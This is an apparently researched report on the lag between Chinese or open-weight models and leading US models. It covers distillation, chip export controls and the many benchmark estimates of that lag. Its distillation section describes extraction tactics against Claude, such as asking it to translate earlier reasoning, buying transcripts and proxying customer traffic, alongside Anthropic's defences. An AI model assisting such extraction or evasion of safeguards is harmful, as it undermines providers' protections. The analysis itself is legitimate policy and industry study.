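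In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If ByteDance's models trailed those of similar Chinese laboratories, the gap would suggest how much distillation helps, but only very roughly, because ByteDance also differs from Moonshot and Z.ai in money, chips and business.

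Lambert's opinion seems to have shifted within a week. On 17 February 2026, he wrote that constant distillation probably explained much of the catch-up, though it was becoming less relevant. After Anthropic's accusations, he wrote that it wasn't crucial and that its effect on the lag would be hard to measure. The second view fits the evidence better for general ability. But the laboratories are unlikely to have made 151 million exchanges with Claude for a negligible benefit. That volume and Anthropic's experiment suggest that distillation saved them substantial time on coding and agent work, perhaps months.

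### Countermeasures in 2026

Anthropic first relied on detecting suspicious accounts, checking customers more carefully and sharing information with other companies. On 31 August it also began protecting the encrypted reasoning. Its service now checks that each block of this reasoning is sent back with the exact conversation that produced it, and rejects the request if anything has changed. The check first applied to new accounts and now covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that produced a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so distillers can't move the blocks they have collected to a new account after a ban.

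A separate filter checks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as requests to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that these measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted through its own platform by 90% to 99%. That figure excludes ordinary answers, and distillers have other sources. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some of them bought users' transcripts from resellers or silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn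 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchased conversations particularly hard to stop. Many Chinese developers have also turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Anthropic's defences can therefore have only a limited effect unless other companies adopt similar ones.

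The US government has responded mostly with warnings and threats. The White House complained of "industrial scale" distillation in April, and two House committees opened an inquiry. In June, export controls still did not cover unauthorized distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. At the same time, the administration said it supported open-weight models and legitimate distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

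Lawfare expects government action to have little effect, because selling access to American models in China is so profitable. The government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls would probably have stopped distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone else from using the models.

### Signs of a longer lag

The best evidence that the defences are working is the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The company had planned to release the model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.5 is about four times that size, so ordinary engineering problems could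 also explain the delay.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, but that forecast combines the effects of the distillation crackdown and chip restrictions. No measurement of the lag yet shows an effect from the crackdown alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October after Anthropic had introduced its main defences, was only about two months behind on one index. Moonshot may have collected most of its data before the defences were in place, so models trained entirely after September will be a better test.

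### Why imitation rarely leads to first place

Training a student model only to imitate its teacher does not push it to become better than the teacher. The loss is lowest when the student assigns the same probabilities as the teacher, including to the teacher's mistakes.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models have matched and at times surpassed their teachers. Lambert gives the example of a Claude Sonnet model that overtook the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it. A laboratory can discard the teacher's wrong answers, combine the strengths of several teachers and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Training a student on its teacher's judgments may also improve it more than training it on the teacher's answers, because recognizing a good solution is often easier than writing one.

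Even so, distillation helps less as the student model approaches its teacher, and a lab can't distill an ability that no other model has. American labs also have better teachers, because they can train on the outputs of internal models that nobody else can use. To take the lead in every area, a Chinese lab would have to rely on its own research and reinforcement learning. Lambert considers the Chinese labs' reinforcement learning systems excellent, but running them at the necessary scale takes many chips.

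## Chips and export controls: how Chinese laboratories train and serve large models

Several Chinese laboratories now serve large models on Chinese chips, and a few companies report training models on them from start to finish. But the leading laboratories still seem to depend on American chips for training, and they have rented many of those chips in data centres outside China. The United States also restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026.

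### What the chips are for

A laboratory needs computing power for the final training run, for the experiments before it and for serving users.

A model's size and training text largely determine how many calculations the final training run needs. With half the chips, the run takes twice as long. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections and usually have to be in one place.

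Before the main training run, researchers test designs, data and training methods on smaller models. They can run these tests on older chips or at several sites. When chips are scarce, they test fewer ideas, which does little harm to the current model but slows development of the next one.

Serving a model takes little computation per user, but the total grows with the number of users. A laboratory without enough chips has to raise prices, limit its customers or accept slower answers. Publishing the weights eases the problem because American companies such as Fireworks can run the model on their own chips, but the laboratory then loses the revenue.

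Serving and training overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model spends most of its time writing attempts, the same work as answering users. A chip that is only good at serving can therefore still help train a model. MiniMax reports that reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30–40% of the computing power it uses for research and development.

### The American rules in December 2026

The United States introduced broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on it. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It later required licences for the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, which led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky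 and colleagues, 2026).

The government has also loosened its policy at times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

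Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has three main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that starts providing this later needs a licence as well.
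- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the chips go to an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier meets reporting requirements.
- Foreign factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is exempt from the controls.

Officials will consider each data-centre application separately, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

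The threshold for "large amounts" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

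DeepSeek trained V3 in 55 days on 2,048 H800s. With 750 H100s, the run would have taken about five months. V4 Pro needs about three times as many calculations as V3, so its run would take about 15 months on the same 750 chips. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough chips overseas without a licence to run experiments, but hardly enough to train a flagship model before it is out of date.

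The market seems to have reacted quickly. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. At the November rate, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year.

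### Computing power on each side

Good figures for individual laboratories are scarce. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, put China's total AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the total refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals the computing power of roughly 2.6 million H100s. The laboratories have only part of this, because the total covers the whole country and includes chips not used for large language models.

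The best comparison with the United States is Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, in which the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and both countries have built many more since.

The difference between individual companies may be larger still. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, while the largest Chinese training cluster that Chi and Xu mention has 50,000 chips. The chips aren't equally powerful, so these counts aren't a reliable measure of the difference in computing power.

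### How sparse models save computation

Chinese laboratories have made up for some of this shortage with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or 3%. Its final training run can be estimated in three steps:

1. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.
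2. DeepSeek needed 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, V4 Pro would need 8.2 million chip-hours.
3. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this costs about $16 million.

If V4 Pro used all its parameters for every token, the same calculation would give about $540 million. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters could be much smaller and still perform as well.

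Like the figure for V3, the $16 million for V4 Pro covers only the final run, and it leaves out most of the reinforcement learning. MiniMax used 20% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on M4, and the same share would add about $3 million to V4 Pro's cost. A well-funded start-up could afford a final run of this size even if the true cost were several times higher, but getting thousands of good chips in one place for months is harder.

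More efficient attention saves memory as well as computation. When M4 writes a token, it uses an index to predict which blocks of the earlier text matter and reads only those. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told an audience in Shanghai that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. In a text of a million tokens, that would be about 2,000 tokens.

M4's software keeps most of the remaining data on solid-state drives, the kind of storage found in laptops, instead of in the chip's own fast memory. Drives are much slower, so the software loads the blocks for each layer while the chip is still computing the previous one. MiniMax says M4 needs a quarter as much stored data per token as its previous version and can generate text eight times as fast.

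### Serving on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are closest to Nvidia's in serving models. When a model writes text, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so a chip that calculates slowly can still serve models well if it has enough memory. Training depends more on calculating speed. By MiniMax's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's GB300 but only 13% of its calculating speed.

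MiniMax announced that M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (中国宁波网, 2026) gives M4's throughput as 1,589 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 100 tokens per second, so each chip can serve about 16 users at a time.

The comparison doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better than Nvidia's, because MiniMax compared different models as well as different chips. M4 uses 66 billion parameters per token, while Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, uses 104 billion. MiniMax also designed M4 for chips with little memory. The test conditions may have differed too, because MiniMax took Kimi's speed from SemiAnalysis and supplied M4's speed itself. Running M4 on both chips would be a fairer test.

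MiniMax refers to several kinds of chip in M4's pre-training, but names Huawei and Alibaba chips only when discussing serving. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) likewise describes the work on Chinese chips as deployment for serving. M4 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can run a very large model, but weak evidence that they can train one.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that, with an average input of 98,000 tokens, answers typically started after 0.28 seconds and continued at 138 tokens per second. One chip brought in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices, more than twice the rent of a B300. DeepSeek supplied these figures, but others can now test the software. The figures don't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Its last model with well-documented training hardware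 is R1, which used Nvidia's H800.

### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan and China Telecom make the clearest claims about training. Gul writes that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Chi and Xu put the number of chips at 50,000. China Telecom reportedly trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The company showed the live status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips online for three days in November. This is some evidence of a working cluster, but it doesn't rule out the use of other chips.

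Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token, so training it takes about a third as much computation per token as training V4 Pro. ByteDance has also pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, but describes this as experience for larger runs later. Training on Chinese chips clearly works, but it is much less certain that it is fast enough for a frontier model.

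Some accounts say Z.ai trained GLM-5, its February 2026 model, on Huawei chips. But people familiar with the company's plans told reporters that the American rule on overseas data centres could delay the much larger GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule could hardly cause that delay if Z.ai were training GLM-5.5 entirely on Huawei chips in China, so the company evidently still wants American chips for the new model.

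### The case that the controls helped China

Some researchers argue that the controls pushed China towards efficient and open models. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022, Chinese researchers shifted their attention towards cheaper fine-tuning, model compression and more efficient serving. Developers also copied more language-model code from public repositories around major American policy announcements, with an increase of 0.143 copies per repository per week for those associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

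The difference between these increases is one extra copy per repository about every eight weeks. It is also only an association, because new Chinese models came out in the same years and developers may have copied the code because the models were good.

MiniMax's account of M4 is more direct evidence, because the company says it redesigned the model's attention to cope with scarce memory. But Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. American laboratories can also adopt the methods that Chinese ones publish and run them on more chips, so efficiency alone doesn't close the gap.

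The argument is stronger for the chips themselves. If Chinese laboratories had been able to buy any Nvidia chip, they would have had less reason to write software for Huawei's. Huawei has contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a popular program for serving models, so that new models can run on its Ascend chips with little extra work. The controls may have slowed the laboratories while helping their domestic suppliers.

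### The nine-month forecast

The forecast that Chinese models could fall nine months behind came from DeepSeek researchers. In October 2026 they estimated that their lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, The News International reports. As the newspaper describes it, the estimate depends only on distillation. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, however, mentions the nine months alongside export controls and immature Chinese chips, which makes the forecast look like an estimate of their combined effect.

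Nine months is probably too high an estimate for that effect alone, because laboratories can still get American models' answers from other sources. However, the researchers made their estimate before the November rule, so it may not account for the loss of overseas chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation can weaken the effect of chip controls. A laboratory that loses both distillation and overseas chips may fall further behind than DeepSeek expected.

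In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. They put distillation, smuggled chips, bought training environments and espionage in the second group. DeepSeek's estimate removes only distillation.

Moonshot expects that losing all overseas computing power could stretch its usual six months between major releases to 12 or more, according to people familiar with the company. As a rough illustration, if each new model is four months behind on the day it comes out, a six-month schedule lets the lag grow to ten months before the next release, with an average of seven. A 12-month schedule lets it grow to 16, with an average of ten.

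That example assumes no other laboratory releases a better open-weight model in between. During the past year another laboratory usually did, but the new rule affects all of them at once. The example also assumes a complete loss of overseas chips, although the Commerce Department may still grant some licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* therefore seems too gloomy for laboratories that can already serve large models on Chinese chips. An average lag of nine months or more is plausible in 2027 if they lose most of their overseas chips and most of their access to American models, but neither had happened by early December 2026.

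## Whether the lag has shrunk since 2023

The lag has clearly shrunk since 2023, mostly before February 2025. Open-weight models needed about 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and they now usually trail the best closed models by two to six months on well-known tests. Since DeepSeek released R1, evaluators have disagreed about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. It has probably kept shrinking in coding and agent work, but it has changed little on broader measures.

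### Three averages from Epoch AI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each score that closed models had reached since January 2023, it measured how long open-weight models took to match it. The average was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI rounds to three months in its headline.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and counted the days since the best closed model was last at that level. The average lag was four months.

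Epoch AI describes the lag as slightly longer than before, but the difference is too small to mean much. Both studies count an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the difference in their scores could be due to chance. When Epoch AI required a higher score in the May study, the average lag rose from four months to six. That increase is larger than the difference between the two studies.

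The measured lag can depend heavily on how near-ties are treated. Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 in July 2024, two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 33 days earlier. Epoch AI counts the two as level, so on this measure open-weight models had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. If Llama's score doesn't count as a match, open-weight models probably didn't catch up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until December, when DeepSeek V3 scored 132.

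Epoch AI's separate comparison of Chinese and American models, with data up to December 2025, gives a longer average lag of seven months. The lag ranged from four months to 14, the longest being the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two comparisons differ in three ways that could explain the different averages. This one treats models as level only if they are within one ECI point of each other. It leaves out Llama, which was the best open-weight model for part of 2024. It also averages over days, which gives a long wait like GPT-4's more weight than averaging over scores does.

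Applying one strict rule throughout shows more clearly whether the lag is shrinking. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long it took an open-weight model to outscore each of five record-setting closed models.

| Closed model | Released | Open-weight model that passed it | Weights published | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
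| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, July update | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 5.7 months |

The lag roughly doubled during 2025 and then fell again, but not to its level at R1's release. These estimates are imprecise because each score has a margin of error of several points. For example, the May 2025 update of R1 missed o1's score by 0.6 points. If it had reached that score, o1's lead would have lasted 5.3 months instead of 7.2.

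### Fewer months, but not fewer points

The lag has shortened since 2023 partly because the leading models are improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best closed models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while models without extended reasoning gained six a year. A seven-point lead takes 14 months to build at the slower pace and six months at the faster one. A follower's lag in months would therefore fall by more than half even if it stayed seven points behind.

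The average gap between open-weight and closed models was seven points in the October 2025 study and eight in the May 2026 study.

Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small performance gap does not necessarily mean a short lag, because two models can get similar scores on a test that both have nearly mastered, even if one came out half a year earlier.

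### Does the lag halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim that the lag has shrunk. For each of their three eras, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model on that era's benchmarks. They conclude that this time halves with each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
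| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6.1 months |

The lag first halved, from 17 months to 8.5. It then fell by 43% if the era of agents starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but by only 28% if it starts with GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues start with Opus 4.5 because it was the first model reliable enough for agentic work, although they found that GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks.

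Choosing other starting models changes the result much more. GPT-4o also belongs to the early era, and open-weight models took about seven months to match it. If the reasoning era starts with the December version of o1, the lag was a little over five months. Starting the last era with GPT-5.2 makes the series seven, five and six months, which shows no trend. This selection is no more objective than the original, but a real halving should depend less on which models are chosen.

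The 17-month estimate may also be too long. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the early benchmarks and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, so an earlier open-weight model may have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo unnoticed. On the ECI, the Chinese model Yi-34B was slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers, though both scores are very uncertain.

The lag in the last era also looks different on a general index. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same ECI score, about 150, but GPT-5 came out three and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6 passed both in April 2026. That was 4.8 months after Opus 4.5, which matches the lag Cloutier and colleagues found, but 8.4 months after GPT-5. The best defence of measuring from Opus 4.5 is that they wanted to measure agent work, in which it was a larger step than its general score suggests.

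Closed laboratories also sped up, from one leading release every 213 days in the first era to one every 51 days in the third. Measured in closed releases, the lag was therefore no shorter at the end than at the beginning. It was 2.4 releases for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.2 for o1-preview, and between 2.9 and 3.7 for the first agent models.

Safety testing before release doesn't weaken the case that the lag has halved. If closed laboratories now spent longer on these tests, followers would look faster, but Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5. Adding these delays would lengthen the early lag more than the recent one.

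A bigger problem is that their benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their agent benchmarks, yet they say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to how easy it is to train models for public tests.

### How a lag grows between releases

Raschka measures the lag on the day an open-weight model's weights come out, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

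| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

The lag halved between R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it was hardly shorter in November 2026 than it had been for Llama more than two years earlier. With only four models, either comparison could be misleading.

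These lags are also measured on the day a follower publishes its weights, when the lag is shortest. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December, 29 days later, nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

A lag measured this way grows by one day every day, even if the closed laboratories release nothing. It falls only when someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. On 4 November the lag dropped to 64 days, from about 195 if no other open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3 on the index in the meantime.

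The gap in points, by contrast, changes only when a model comes out. On 3 December it was 31 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337.

If new leaders appear at regular intervals and are equally far behind at release, the average lag is easy to calculate:

average lag = lag at release + half the time until the next leader

If a new leading model is released every 52 days, the average lag is 26 days longer than the lag at release, and if one is released every 100 days, it is 50 days longer. More frequent releases therefore shorten the average lag even if each new model is no closer to the frontier than the last.

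The lag's daily growth also explains some of the disagreement between evaluators. From 27 July to 3 December, the lag on Raschka's index averaged about 130 days, or 4.3 months, again assuming that nothing overtook K3 before November. Both Kimi models trailed by less than that on release. The average is close to the four months that Epoch AI found for early 2026, although the indices and periods differ.

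### The other long series

The tracker by yaroslavvb also measures the lag at release, and shows it falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It scores every model on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which keeps the scale constant. But old models score very low on such hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that the ranking of the lowest-scoring models is noisy. yaroslavvb dropped one model from early 2024 because the index ranked it above several stronger ones.

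A post from the same month, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew this kind of chart with ECI scores. The two curves diverged, and only the one based on the Artificial Analysis index fell sharply at the end. The post suggests that the index may exaggerate the fall because it doesn't account for scores flattening near the top of a benchmark.

Dborin points to large differences between subjects as another cause. His average lag over 18 benchmarks stayed flat, but on the coding index, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other tests the lag increased moderately.

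Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from METR. METR, a research organization, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, a lead of about 4.4 months. The task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, calls its calculation simplified. Such forecasts are also fragile, as scaling01's conflicting dates for the same event showed.

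In March 2026, the research programme SPAR (2026) found that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed substantially since 2023, though its size varied nearly fivefold across three metrics. SPAR did not give an average lag in months. Laboratories' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. Self-reporting may therefore inflate results for both countries' models without changing the gap much.

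The investor Tunguz (2026) compared open and closed models using Arena's ratings, which are based on people's votes. In them, closed models led by a very large margin in 2023, and the two sides were close for nearly a year after R1. Closed models then pulled ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5. On the ECI, however, the lag grew most during the period when Arena's ratings were close. The likeliest explanation is that hard benchmarks detect differences that people don't notice in ordinary answers.

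| Estimate | Date | Measure | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open and closed | October 2025 | ECI, average over scores since 2023 | 3.5 months | Varied, with no steady trend |
| Epoch AI, China and US | Data to December 2025 | ECI, daily average since 2023 | 7 months | Shorter than the 14-month peak of May 2024 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed | May 2026 | ECI, daily average for 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without near-ties | Slightly longer |
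| *How far behind are open models?* | About May 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones | Longer than in January 2025 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at release | 3.4 months | Shorter |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Different benchmarks for each era | 4.8 or 6.1 months | Shorter |
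| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Shorter |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, at release | 2.1 months | Shorter since R1, similar to Llama in 2024 |

*How far behind are open models?*, the LessWrong study of private and public tests, found that the lag was shortest around the time of R1's release. The government series can't show whether the lag has shrunk since 2023, because CAISI changed its tests between its two estimates and AISI's series covers only hacking.

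None of these estimates puts open-weight models ahead, and most of the recent ones put the lag at two to six months. They differ mainly on how the lag has changed since R1. The series that show the clearest narrowing, such as yaroslavvb's index and the latest benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, weight coding and agent work heavily. Broader collections of tests show no change or a longer lag. Both results can be right if Chinese laboratories have concentrated on the work that customers pay for most.

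### Start dates and end dates

Whether the lag appears to have shrunk depends on the starting date and the source. It appears to have shrunk since May 2024, when Chinese models had just matched GPT-4, 14 months after its release, but to have grown since July 2024, when Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model. On yaroslavvb's tracker, the lag peaked with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while the LessWrong study puts the low point around R1, less than a month later.

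The end date matters just as much, because the lag drops suddenly with each new leading open-weight model. On 26 January 2026, the best open-weight model on the ECI was DeepSeek V3.2, which scored just below o3, so the lag was 9.4 months. Kimi K2.5 came out the next day and scored between o3 and GPT-5, which cut the lag to 5.7 months. Including that extra day could have changed a study's conclusion from open-weight models falling behind to catching up.

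Claims that the lag has shrunk tend to appear just after a release, when journalists and analysts are paying attention and the lag is shortest. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap on its Intelligence Index was six points on 30 April 2026. The gap was three points when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so a series that ended there would show it halving in six months. Four days later, it was 12 points on the new version of the index.

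Extrapolating a trend line makes the problem worse. The line in Dborin's June article, which Dborin himself distrusted, showed the lag reaching zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

A fair comparison uses the same point in the release cycle at both dates, or an average over several cycles. Measured on each model's release day, the lag fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 on Raschka's index, but rose from 4.3 months to 5.7 on the ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is the best evidence that the lag is now shorter than in January 2025, but it comes from one model on one index.

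## What a lead of a few months is worth, and what could lengthen or end it

The American lead could last for years even if it never grows beyond a few months, because American companies keep improving their models too. The lead earns them a lot where customers want the best model available, but little in routine work. A lead this short has so far been less valuable to governments than it sounds, but it would become more valuable if AI began to greatly speed up AI research.

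### Why the followers stay behind

Lambert attributes the lag to the new tasks that closed models keep making possible. Eventually an open-weight model can do the same task, and its price drops sharply. By then the best closed models can do something more valuable, and the customers who pay most have moved on to that. In February 2026 Lambert thought that by far the most likely outcome was for this pattern to continue, with open-weight models six to nine months behind.

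Cloutier and colleagues describe much the same cycle but emphasize the copying. At the start of each era, one laboratory turns some promising research into a much better model. Its competitors then work out what it did and reproduce it. Even if the time this takes really does halve with each era, from 4.8 months to 2.4 and then 1.2, it would never reach zero, and the followers would remain behind. A follower would get ahead only if it started the next era itself or the leaders ran out of new tasks.

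Copying may also get harder as tasks get longer. The economist Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, gives a simple formula for a model that has only learned to imitate a stronger one. If it has a small chance ε of straying from the stronger model's path at each step, and the steps are independent, then over a task of T steps:

chance of straying at least once = 1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model that only imitates has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. It then faces situations that its training examples never covered. The leading Chinese laboratories use plenty of reinforcement learning, which gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so this calculation describes the limits of pure imitation better than it describes Kimi K3.

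Lambert expects the leaders' customers to become a bigger advantage. People who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex at work constantly give the models new problems, and their reactions show which attempts worked. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he called this the first clear technical area that closed laboratories could dominate. He also expected Chinese laboratories to have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of 2026, and their models to suffer three to nine months later. That trouble was not yet obvious in July, when Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion.

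In February, Lambert could imagine an open-weight model taking the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in the cost of training, and he called predicting one science fiction. Kimi K3 changed his view somewhat, and he wrote in Interconnects that it should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright, because Moonshot had come so close with far less money. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who rates Moonshot's researchers about as highly as those of the American laboratories but says that a laboratory without an advantage in scale doesn't win. If Patel is right, the lead depends mostly on chips, so American chip restrictions are important to how long it lasts.

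### Models that the laboratories hold back

The public lag leaves out the time when only a laboratory and its selected partners can use a model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, and selected partners had it nine weeks before that public release.

Chinese laboratories also hold their models for a while before release, so it would be wrong to add the whole 105 days to the lag. The lag between the laboratories themselves is roughly:

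private lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

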